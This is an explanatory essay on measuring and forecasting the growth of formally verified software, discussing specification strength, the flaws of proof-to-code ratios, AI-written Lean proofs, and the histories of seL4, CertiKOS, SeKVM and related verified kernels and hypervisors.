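# The growth in size of formally verified software, and what it can forecast

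## What formally verified software is, and why its size is used in forecasts

Formally verified software comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do. The proof covers every input the program could receive. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Alan Turing in 1949 and dates the first supporting tools to the early 1970s.

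For most of the time since then, formal verification stayed a research pursuit. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) attributes this to economics, since for most systems the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Language models have started to change how these costs compare. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

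### One small program

Take a function that receives two whole numbers and returns the larger one. In the programming language C it fits on a line:

```
int max(int x, int y) { return (x > y) ? x : y; }
```

The part after "return" means: if x is greater than y, give back x, otherwise give back y. Prevosto, in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, an introduction to a notation for specifying C programs, opens with this function and gives it a specification of two clauses:

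```
result >= x  and  result >= y
result == x  or   result == y
```

Someone must now prove that, for every pair of numbers x and y, the returned value satisfies both clauses. The program has one branch, so the proof has two cases. If x is greater than y, the function returns x, which is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them, so both clauses hold. If x is not greater than y, the function returns y, and both clauses hold for the same reason. These two cases cover every possible pair, so the proof is complete without anyone running the program.

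To test max, by contrast, a programmer runs it on some chosen pairs, such as (3, 5) and (5, 3), and checks the answers. On a typical machine, each of the two numbers can take about 4.3 billion values, which makes roughly 18 billion billion pairs. A computer that tried a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to try them all. So programmers test a sample, and a version of max that gave the wrong answer for only one pair would almost certainly pass.

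Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. Donaldson still moved from formal methods to randomised testing around 2014, because random testing finds real bugs in programs of millions of lines, and formal proof could not handle programs nearly that large. For decades, developers had to choose between weak assurance for software of any size and strong assurance for small programs.

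The strength of the assurance depends on the specification. Without its second clause, the specification of max would accept a function that always returns the largest number the machine can hold, since that number is at least as large as x and y. Similarly, the tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, shows that if the specification of an absolute-value function requires only a result of zero or more, a function that always returns zero meets it. Even the two-clause specification of max is incomplete. In Prevosto's notation, a function may change any variable it can access unless the specification lists which ones it may change, so a max that returned the right answer but also erased an unrelated variable would satisfy both clauses. Adding such a list as a further clause prevents this. Prevosto expects that specifications of real programs will usually be partial,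 with informal descriptions covering the rest.

Two kinds of specification are very common in verified software. Functional correctness means that a program does everything its full specification requires. Memory safety means only that the program never reads or writes memory it should not. A version of max that finds the largest number in a list can show the difference. If it reads past the end of the list, it is not memory-safe. If it always returns zero without looking at the list, it is memory-safe but not functionally correct.

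Memory safety is a narrower property than functional correctness, but it is still worth having. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a blog post on defending software against AI-assisted attacks, attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. But a million lines proved memory-safe and ten thousand lines proved functionally correct are different achievements and do not belong on the same growth curve.

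### Who supplies the proof

The proof for max takes a few sentences, but the proof for a real program can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The tools differ in who has to write those lines.

With a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof and the system checks it step by step. Donaldson puts these tools at the "highly manual" end of the field. They let the user write a proof as intricate as the program requires. But the proof can become enormous, and the people writing it never quite know how close they are to finishing, because a small supporting fact may turn out to need extra machinery, which they must then add to every theorem that relies on that fact.

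With a solver-based verifier, such as Dafny or F*, the user writes annotations next to the code. The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which searches for a proof. For max, the two clauses are all the annotation the tool should need. The list version contains a loop, and the proof has to work however many times the loop runs, so the user must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true at every pass. Here it could be "the best number so far is at least as large as every number already examined, and is one of them." When the loop has examined the whole list, that statement becomes the specification. Donaldson describes finding such invariants as the central burden of this style of verification.

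Automated proofs can be brittle. Solvers rely on rules of thumb, so a change that makes no logical difference, such as renaming a variable, can cause a proof that previously succeeded to fail or run out of time. Donaldson notes that engineers on an authorization engine at Amazon Web Services saw this brittleness grow with their codebase until it delayed deployments. Anyone extrapolating the size of verified software should consider this problem, since it worsens with size and does not show up in small examples.

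### The proof checker and the trusted base

Readers do not have to take the author's word for a 200,000-line proof written in a proof assistant, because the system includes a proof checker, a small program whose only job is to accept or reject finished proofs. (The literature usually calls it the kernel, a word that also means the core of an operating system.) According to Lean's reference manual, users may build automation as elaborate as they like, but whatever it produces has to pass the checker, so a bug in the automation cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) puts the size of such a checker at a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit in full. De Moura, who is Lean's chief architect, also points to independent reimplementations in other languages that serve as cross-checks. Solver-based verifiers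 do not generally work this way, and their users usually have to trust the solver too.

This design lets people use proofs written by an AI without having to trust the AI. If a language model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The worst outcome, according to Donaldson, is wasted time and resources, provided that the checker works correctly and the specification is right. The checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

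The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold. It includes the specification, the proof checker, and the mathematical model of the programming language or hardware. A proof about max shows that the C code, interpreted according to a model of C, returns the larger number. Whether the chip does so depends on the compiler, unless someone has verified the compiler too.

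Two incidents from 2026 show where problems with verified software come from in practice. In the first, AI agents had written a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, with a proof that compressing any data of up to a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had another AI agent test the code with several bug-finding tools. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory error in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash the part of the library that opens archive files, for which nobody had proved anything. The specification was also too narrow to cover everything a user wants from zlib, since a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it.

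The second incident concerns the proof assistant itself. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presents a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. Engineers at the security firm had found a text-handling function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. With that option on, the two answers contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The proof checker was not at fault. Lean can print the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one includes an extra entry for trusting the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. The incident shows why somebody should read a machine-written proof's list of assumptions before counting it.

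### From verified programs to a forecast

The lines in a verified program are easy to count, and the counts have gone up over the years. This suggests a way to forecast when verified programs will be as large as the software that matters for AI, by measuring how fast the size of the largest one has grown and extrapolating. If the largest verified program today has S lines, the target has T lines and the largest size doubles every d years, it would reach the target in d × log₂(T/S) years. Going from 10,000 lines to a million takes 6.6 doublings, which is about twenty years if the doubling time is three years (an invented figure) and less than seven if it is one year.

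The answer matters for AI safety because several safety proposals depend on proofs about the software around a model, or about the model itself. Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that serves language models to their users, where a flaw could break the isolation between customers' queries. Such plans deserve money and attention now if proofs can reach that size within a few years. Otherwise, AI developers will have to rely on other safeguards in the meantime.

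A second route to a forecast goes through cost. Kleppmann works out that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took half a person-day for every line of code. At that rate a million lines would take 500,000 person-days, or around 2,300 person-years. This assumes that a line in a large program costs no more than a line in a small one, and the post from A Strange Attractor argues that it does. On the limited data available, the post takes effort to grow with the square of program size:

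```
effort = P × (n / L)²
```

Here L is the size of a reference project in lines, P the person-years it took, and n the size of the new program. The post uses seL4 as the reference, rounded to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. Linux, at about 40 million lines, is 4,000 times as large, so by this formula it would take 16 million times the effort.

The post then estimates the largest program that a given effort could verify. It caps the effort at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into Linux, and considers various factors by which AI might speed up the proving. The table compares the post's rule with the simpler assumption that effort per line is constant.

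| AI speed-up | Largest program, constant cost per line | Largest program, effort growing with the square of size |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.75 million lines | about 190,000 lines |
| 10 times | 37.5 million lines | about 610,000 lines |
| 100 times | 375 million lines | about 1.9 million lines |

A Strange Attractor rounds the right-hand column down to 100,000, 500,000 and one million lines. With a hundredfold speed-up, the constant-cost rule would allow Linux and every web browser to be verified, while the square rule would allow only about a twentieth of Linux. So the assumption about how proofs grow matters even more here than the assumption about AI, and there is little evidence for how proofs grow. The post acknowledges that its cost estimate uses a single data point and leaves out the work of writing specifications.

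A forecast of this kind needs seven inputs:

1. A unit of size. Lines of code, lines of specification and lines of proof are three separate counts, and seL4 is either a project of 8,700 lines or one of 200,000, depending on which of them a source reports.
2. The series of largest verified artefacts, where an artefact is one program or library together with its specification and proof. The series has to keep kinds of software and strengths of property apart, and the growth rate comes from it.
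3. The effort per verified line, usually in person-years.
4. The law by which proofs grow as programs get larger.
5. The effect of AI provers. A Strange Attractor thought a speed-up of 3 to 10 times the most plausible over the next few years, short of a major effort. Anthropic's 123 libraries suggest that for some properties the figure is already too low.
6. The costs that stay when proofs are cheap, such as deciding what the specification should be, keeping proofs in step with changing code, and getting anyone to adopt the result.
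7. The sizes to be reached, which depend on what a proof about an AI system would have to cover: the software that serves the model, the operating system underneath it, or the model's own billions of parameters.

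## What a line count measures and what it hides

The size of seL4 depends on which code is counted, even though a unit of size looks like the easiest of the seven inputs to supply. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a readable form of machine instructions. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C. It leaves out the assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code, which start the machine. The verified part is therefore about a seventh smaller than the familiar figure of 8,700.

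The size of the proof depends even more on who is counting. Trustworthy Systems gives 200,000 lines, all handwritten, as do 2009 slides from NICTA, the Australian institute where the group then worked. But Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's builders, writes in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that the 200,000 lines include some generated by software, and that people wrote 165,000. Ringer and colleagues report 480,000 lines for 2014, but that figure combines specification and proof. It also reflects new theorems about the same kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes added proofs that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does and that the kernel enforces access control.

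Comparing projects is even harder because they may measure proofs in different units. Trustworthy Systems knew of only one formal proof larger than seL4's, from the Verisoft project, which reported about 245,000 proof steps. Without a way to convert steps to lines, nobody can tell which proof was larger.

### The same code with a longer proof

Careful counting would settle some of these discrepancies. Heiser's main objection is to what people do with the counts afterwards, and a small example makes the case. A function called sort takes a list of integers, A, and returns a list, R, with the same numbers in ascending order. A specification of sort could include up to five conditions:

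```
1. R is a list of integers
2. R has the same length n as A
3. R[i-1] <= R[i]   for 0 < i < n
4. R[i] occurs in A   for 0 <= i < n
5. every integer occurs equally often in R and in A
```

If the input is [1, 0, 1], the right answer is [0, 1, 1]. Conditions 1 and 2 alone accept [7, 7, 7]. Condition 3 rules out lists in the wrong order, but a function that ignores its input and returns [0, 1, 2] still passes. Condition 4 excludes that answer because 2 does not occur in the input. It still allows [0, 0, 1], which has one zero too many. Adding condition 5 leaves only the right answer.

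Conditions 1 to 4 are not enough, even if no number occurs twice in the input. Given [3, 1, 2], a function could return [1, 1, 1], which has the right length, never decreases and contains only numbers from the input. Heiser writes that the four conditions would be enough in this case, and leaves condition 5 in words, expecting to get a more formal version wrong. If an expert can make a mistake in a specification this short, the specification of a kernel deserves at least as much scrutiny as its proof.

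Now suppose sort works by repeatedly swapping neighbouring elements that are in the wrong order. Condition 2 takes almost no proof, since a swap doesn't change the length. Condition 3 requires a loop invariant that describes which part of the list is already in order. Condition 5 requires a definition of "equally often" and a proof that swaps preserve this property. The proof grows each time the specification becomes more demanding, even though the code stays the same.

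The proof-to-code ratio, which is lines of proof divided by lines of verified code, therefore grows too. In an invented example, one team proves conditions 1 to 3 for a ten-line sort in 30 lines, a ratio of 3, and another proves all five in 80 lines, a ratio of 8. Someone who saw only the ratios would think the first team more efficient, although a function that ignores its input could satisfy that team's theorem.

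The code can also vary while the specification stays fixed. Some sorting algorithms are much longer than others, but all of them meet the same five conditions if implemented correctly. Heiser expects a longer algorithm to need a longer proof in a proof assistant, but perhaps not a much longer one in a solver-based verifier. If the proof stayed the same length, the longer program would have the better ratio of proof to code.

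Counting lines of specification helps, but it does not measure the strength of a theorem either. If every integer occurs as often in one list as in the other, the two lists must have the same length and the same members, so condition 5 makes conditions 2 and 4 redundant. Conditions 1, 3 and 5 therefore form a shorter specification than conditions 1 to 4, yet guarantee more.

### Six systems and their ratios

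Heiser's complaint began with a table in a peer-reviewed paper, which he doesn't name in the post because the fault is so widespread. The table listed six verified systems with their proof-to-code ratios. seL4 had 20 lines of proof for each line of code, and some of the others had between 5 and 7.5, which looked like a three- or fourfold gain in efficiency since seL4.

Heiser then collected the counts behind the ratios, partly from the paper's authors. They are in thousands of lines:

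| System | Tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof to code | Proof to specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle (proof assistant) | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | Rocq (proof assistant) | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | Rocq (proof assistant) | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | Dafny (solver-based) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| XXX | Verus (solver-based) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
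| YYY | Verus (solver-based) | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

CertiKOS is another operating-system kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure server programs. XXX and YYY are placeholders for two systems written in Rust, and Verus is a tool for verifying Rust programs. Some ratios differ slightly from what the rounded counts would give.

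The ranking of the systems depends on whether proof length is divided by the length of the code or of the specification. seL4 has the most proof per line of code, somewhat more than CertiKOS, but CertiKOS has twice as much proof per line of specification as seL4. seL4 also has by far the longest specification, more than three times as long as CertiKOS's and eight times as long as XXX's. Heiser takes this as a sign that seL4 is the most complex of the six systems, which would explain much of the length of its proof.

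The ratios also changed when the counts did. YYY's ratio was 7.5 in the original table and is 2.3 in Heiser's version, which includes some updated figures. This threefold change is about as large as the progress the original table appeared to show.

Even with perfect counts, the ratio of proof to code is a fair way to compare large and small systems only if proofs grow in proportion to programs. Heiser cites Matichuk and colleagues (2015), who found that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. By that rule, a small system would have a lower ratio just because it is small. XXX is an exception: it is the smallest of the six systems but has a higher ratio than three of the others. Heiser suspects the reason is fixed overhead, which makes up a larger share of the work in small projects, but six systems are too few to confirm this.

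The tool also matters, because the work an automatic solver does adds no lines of proof. A ratio of 5 in Dafny and 19 in Isabelle therefore measure different things. Heiser accepts that less proof has to be written when a solver succeeds, but he considers solvers very limited in how complex a specification they can handle.

Heiser calls the ratio "a meaningless metric". Heiser helped build seL4, which scores worst on it, and so has some interest in dismissing it, but the sorting example is valid regardless of who presents it. The ratio does seem meaningless for comparing unrelated projects or for showing that verification takes less effort than it used to.

 

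The sorting example rules out both of those uses, but the ratio has some narrower ones. Within a single project, where the tool, the team and the style of specification stay the same, it gives a rough estimate of how much proof the next component will need. In seL4, functions with longer specifications also tend to have more code, so code size is a usable stand-in for specification length there. A very low ratio can also be a reason to check what was proved and how. If somebody reports a large verified program with hardly any proof, the property is probably a narrow one, or a solver did most of the proving.

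### When a machine writes the proof

People who write proofs by hand have a reason to keep them short, because every line takes time. Language models weaken that constraint, and one proof in pure mathematics helps measure by how much. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a library of 17 million lines of code.

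On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, posted a rewrite produced with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the rewrite's compact edition at about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition at 300,000. The theorem statements are identical to the original's, and both the original and the compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks. So the proof shrank by a factor of more than a hundred while the specification stayed the same.

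Almost all of these "lines of code" are lines of proof, because the theorem is not about a program. An interactive map of the original, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, locates the whole claim in two of its 175,187 files. One file defines four propositions. The other proves them and the standard statement of the hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining files.

The exact factor depends on what each count includes. The map's total for the original is 17,374,215 lines, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers found no comments in them. The compact edition's 76,000 lines are code only. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the total is 95,000 lines with comments and 113,000 with both comments and blank lines.

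| Version | Code only | All lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 113,000 |

The 15 million is Sernau's starting figure, as quoted by Jay, and presumably leaves out blank lines. If so, the proof shrank about 200-fold counting only code and about 150-fold counting all lines. Jay's headline reduction of over 99.5%, or about 230-fold, compares all the lines of the original with only the code of the compact edition.

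None of these counts includes Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics that both versions depend on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists Mathlib's 8,322 files separately from those of the proof. Mathlib has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website. If the whole library were counted in both versions, the original would be only about nine times as long as the compact edition.

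*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge as betting that most of the original proof is unnecessary, so a factor of 150 may be a poor guide to how much a typical machine-written proof would shrink. The two editions of the rewrite are a fairer comparison, because the same team wrote both for the same theorems. The readable edition still has four times as much code as the other.

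Deleting unused lines would not have revealed the shorter length. Jay describes a volunteer project that used automatic tools to delete everything the final theorems did not need. It removed at most about 8% of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled. Most of the original was in use, but replaceable. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, repackaged it, and replaced some parts with different arguments. Even 76,000 lines may not be the minimum. Jay quotes an outside developer who had covered roughly 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines before Anthropic's version appeared.

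A forecast that used lines of proof would have gone badly wrong that week, because the same theorem would be either an enormous record or no record, depending on the version counted. The original has 36 times as many lines as seL4 had of specification and proof in 2014. That is 5.2 doublings, or more than fifteen years of growth at the invented doubling time of three years. The compact edition has less than a quarter as many lines as seL4 had.

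Counting theorems instead of lines does not solve the problem. Maier gives a volunteers' count of around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the original, whereas Rubinstein reports that one proof checker went through 1,484,729 declarations, including auxiliary ones generated by Lean itself. Length does matter to whoever runs the checks. Jay reports 21 hours to compile the original on a powerful cloud machine, and one to two hours for the new version on an ordinary one with Mathlib already built. But these figures measure computing time, and we can infer little from them about how much has been achieved.

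### Rules for a usable series

A series of size records can still be useful if every entry follows the same rules.

1. Count code, specification and proof separately, and note whether each count includes comments, blank lines, generated lines and libraries. Only code that the theorem covers is verified code, so seL4 enters with 7,500 lines of C. Programs written inside a proof assistant need particular care, because all three kinds of line can sit in the same files. Ringer and colleagues give about 35,000 lines for the original version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, but only 13% of them, or roughly 4,600, are the compiler itself. Verified code should be the main measure of size, since people state the size of targets such as Linux in lines of code.

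2. Record the property proved. Functional correctness and memory safety belong on separate curves. When a team proves something new about an old program, as the seL4 team did with access control, the result is stronger but the program is no larger.

3. Record whether the proof is about source code or machine code. One line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so the two counts do not mix. A proof about the machine code also removes the compiler from the trusted base. The first seL4 proof was about C, while Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries are about compiled code.

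4. Keep single artefacts apart from totals. Those 123 libraries are 123 entries, and only the largest could set a size record. If effort grows with the square of size, a hundred programs of 1,000 lines take a hundredth of the effort of one program of 100,000 lines. Heiser makes a similar argument for splitting a system into modules, but doubts that it would help with seL4, where almost everything is connected to everything else.

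5. Keep deployed systems apart from demonstrations. The authors of a demonstration can leave out whatever is hard to prove. Heiser reports that every supposedly simpler alternative to seL4 so far has given up some generality or performance. CompCert, by contrast, has compiled flight-control software. The distinction matters more when an AI writes the program as well as the proof, as with the Lean version of zlib, because the code can then run far longer than the task requires, as the first Riemann proof did. Software that people already depended on before anyone verified it has a length that nobody chose for the sake of the record.

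## The largest verified kernels and hypervisors

An operating-system kernel has full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. A hypervisor has similar power over the operating systems it runs, each in its own virtual machine. Researchers have tried to verify such programs since the 1970s because so much depends on comparatively little code. Since 2009, the largest kernel with a full proof has grown only from 8,700 lines to somewhat more than 10,000, though its proof has become several times longer. Recent projects protect far larger systems by shrinking the part that needs a proof.

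### From KIT to Hyper-V

Ng, in *Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, begins the history of verified operating systems with PSOS, a project that ran from 1973 to 1980. Its designers specified a whole system but proved very little about its code. The first finished proof about a kernel's code came in the late 1980s, when William Bevier of the University of Texas at Austin verified KIT. KIT had a few hundred machine instructions and could not be deployed, because the computer it was written for existed only on paper. It switched between a fixed set of tasks, passed messages between them and handled simple devices. Bevier used the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, an early proof tool, to show that each task runs as if it had a machine to itself. Tasks could not share memory or start new tasks.

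Verisoft, a German research project of the 2000s, aimed to verify an entire computer, including the processor, a small kernel, a compiler and the applications. Such a proof requires trusting much less unverified hardware and software than a proof about a kernel's C code. But the processor was a research design. The project's 245,000 proof steps also cover many things besides the kernel, so they can't be used to measure the kernel's size.

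A successor project, Verisoft XT, turned to commercial software. It targeted Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V and PikeOS, a microkernel and hypervisor for embedded systems such as those in aircraft. Both teams used VCC, a solver-based verifier for C. Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of C, and Li, Li and colleagues (2021) put the verified share at 20% in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. That is about 20,000 lines, more than twice the size of seL4. The proofs showed that individual functions met their contracts and kept their data structures consistent, but nobody combined them into a theorem about the whole hypervisor. Hyper-V therefore does not belong on the same curve as seL4, even though it would hold the record by line count alone.

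The PikeOS team also worked on a product already in use, so it could not change the code to make the proofs easier. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team verified some system calls (requests from a program to the kernel), parts of the memory management and parts of the scheduler through every level of the kernel. About a tenth of the code was assembly, which the team translated into C that simulates the processor where a proof needed it. They considered only machines with one processor. They estimate the total at several thousand lines, including annotations.

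Baumann and colleagues concluded that specification had become a worse bottleneck than proof. One PikeOS system call illustrates the problem. According to the manual, it changes the priority of a thread (a running strand of a program) and returns the old priority. But the kernel can interrupt the call partway through, and another thread may then change the priority before the return value is determined, so the call may not return the "old" priority that a reader of the manual would expect. Someone has to decide what the call should do in that case before anyone can prove that it behaves correctly.

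### How seL4's layers fit together

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the mechanisms that need full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and almost all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. This is how it stays near 10,000 lines when mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

Its developers also designed it for proof. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that is easier to reason about than C, and then rewrote it in C by hand for speed. The C programmers gave up features that complicate proofs, such as pointers to local variables, and the kernel switches interrupts off for most of the time it runs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail:

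- The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, defines what each operation does.
- The executable specification, 13,000 lines of Isabelle, defines how the kernel does it. A tool translated it from the Haskell prototype.
- The C implementation has 8,700 lines.

The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code differ. Suppose threads A and B are ready to run, A has the higher priority, and thread C is waiting for input. The abstract specification permits any ready thread or the idle thread, so the scheduler may pick A, B or the idle thread. The executable specification goes through the priorities from the top and picks A. The C code does the same, using linked lists and pointers.

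A lower level refines a higher one if everything it can do is something the higher level permits. Picking A passes this test, and picking the waiting thread C would fail it. To prove refinement for every possible situation, the team defined a relation R between the states of the two levels. It might, for example, match a linked list of threads in memory with the set of threads it stands for. They then proved, for every kind of step:

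```
if    R(a, c)  and the lower level can step from c to c'
then  the higher level can step from a to some a'  with  R(a', c')
```

If the two levels start in matching states, they still match after each step, however long the system runs. The lower level can therefore never do anything that the higher level forbids. The full theorem joins two such proofs:

```
executable specification  refines  abstract specification     110,000 lines
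C implementation          refines  executable specification    55,000 lines
-------------------------------------------------------------------------
C implementation          refines  abstract specification
```

The two refinement proofs add up to Heiser's 165,000 lines. Frameworks, libraries and generated proofs make up the rest of the familiar 200,000.

The upper proof is twice as long as the lower one mainly because it needs invariants, facts that must hold throughout the kernel's operation. For instance, the scheduler's queues duplicate information the kernel also stores with each thread, and the two copies must agree. The team had to show that every kernel operation preserves this agreement, even operations unrelated to scheduling. The executable specification has about 80 such invariants.

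The lower proof exposed 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and early use had found only 16 of them. Most came from typos or misreadings of the specification, but Klein and colleagues judged that many could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable to attack.

### What the 2009 proof left out

The proof did not cover the boot code because the theorems are about a kernel that is already running. They compare the levels from when a program enters the kernel until the kernel returns control.

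The 600 lines of assembly save and restore the processor's registers and manage its caches. Klein and colleagues assumed that this code was correct and did not disturb the memory the C code uses. They also assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler, GCC, translated C as their model of the language prescribes. They were less strict about the kernel's own use of virtual memory (the translation of a program's addresses into physical ones). The proof assistant checked the properties they listed, but they argued only informally that the list was sufficient. The theorem applied to one type of ARM processor with a single core in use.

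### Six times as much proof for the same kernel

The proof has grown ever since. Trustworthy Systems put all the proof files related to seL4 at around 500,000 lines in 2015. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) gives more than 600,000, including proofs about programs that run on top of the kernel. Andronick titled a 2019 conference talk *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million. Heiser puts the kernel itself at 10,000 to 12,000 lines in *seL4* (2026). So the proof is about 6.5 times as long as in 2009, while the kernel has grown by less than 40%.

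Some of the added work removed assumptions. For some configurations, automatic tools supply the proof about the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust GCC, an unverified program of hundreds of thousands of lines. If GCC makes a mistake, the check fails.

A kernel can follow an insecure specification perfectly, so the team also proved three security properties about the abstract specification. These were integrity (a program cannot change data without permission), confidentiality (it cannot learn data without permission) and availability (it cannot take resources away from others). Klein and colleagues found these properties much easier to prove about the specification than about the code, and refinement then extended the results to the code. The theorems hold only if the access rights are set up correctly, so the team also verified a program that does this when the system starts.

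The proofs also expanded to more processors, and according to the seL4 project they now cover versions for Arm, RISC-V and Intel, though not every property is proved on every platform. The proofs still apply only to a single core. A version with better support for real-time tasks is in use, but Heiser does not expect its proof until 2027. None of the proofs rules out timing leaks, where one program infers a secret from how long another takes.

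The defect record is good evidence that these guarantees hold in practice. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. People have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, including the multicore one, and small defects in each unverified part of the verified versions, such as the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. The project is reporting on its own code, but the comparison is fair because the verified and unverified code belong to the same kernel and went through similar testing.

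Attackers have also tested the isolation. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, Boeing ran seL4 on the mission computer of an autonomous helicopter. The attackers were given full control of a Linux virtual machine on board but could not break out of it, although the same team had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. seL4 is now also used in national security systems and in NIO's electric cars.

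### Several processors at once

CertiKOS, a kernel from 2016, was an important advance because its proof accounts for other cores changing shared data while the kernel is in the middle of an operation. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes it as 6,500 lines of C with substantial shared-memory concurrency. A verified compiler connects the proofs about the kernel's C code with those about its assembly. However, Li and colleagues note that the security proof covers only an earlier, sequential version without virtual machines.

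They also give an example of an error that the CertiKOS method would miss. A hypervisor keeps a page table for each virtual machine, which the processor reads to determine which pages of physical memory that machine may use. Suppose the hypervisor has to give virtual machine N page 7, which is free, while page 8 holds private data of virtual machine M. A faulty function locks N's page table, writes 8 into it, immediately replaces the 8 with 7, and releases the lock. The lock stops other software from accessing the table, but it doesn't stop the processor's circuitry from reading it. If N is also running on a second core, it can read M's data while the table contains 8.

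A conventional refinement proof compares the table before and after the lock. The faulty function and a correct one both leave a 7 in the table, so both meet the same specification. Li and colleagues instead require the specification to record every intermediate write that another core could observe, so the faulty function no longer meets it.

Li and colleagues used this method to verify SeKVM, a modified version of Linux's hypervisor, KVM. Together, KVM and Linux have more than two million lines of code. In a 2009 mailing-list post, *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, Heiser had called verification "out of the question" for any kernel that was not a microkernel. Li and colleagues avoided having to verify all of this code by dividing the system in two. A small core called KCore controls all access to the virtual machines' data. Everything else, including the Linux kernel, is in an untrusted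 part called KServ, which can reach that data only through KCore. KCore has 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly, plus a cryptographic library that another team had already verified.

The theorem states that KCore protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data even if an attacker has taken over KServ. It does not cover availability, so KServ may still crash or refuse to run a virtual machine. A proof about fewer than 4,000 lines of code thus establishes data confidentiality and integrity for a system of two million lines. This matters for forecasting because the size of a protected system can grow much faster than the size of the verified code.

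Li and colleagues found most of the bugs in their first version while proving the security properties. In those places KCore followed its specification, but the specification was insecure. seL4's additional security proofs address the same gap. The SeKVM proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware model are correct, and it excludes side channels such as timing. SeKVM was a research prototype, but in most of the team's tests it ran within 10% of the speed of bare hardware.

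Fully verified kernels have not grown. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the solver-based verifier Verus to prove the functional correctness of Atmosphere, a new microkernel in Rust. Atmosphere has 6,000 lines of executable code, fewer than seL4 had sixteen years earlier.

### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, and different customers' machines can share a server. Since 2017 the company's Nitro Hypervisor has isolated these machines from one another. The hypervisor also contains device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS, and its developers had not designed it for verification. AWS therefore moved the isolation code into a separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, according to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*.

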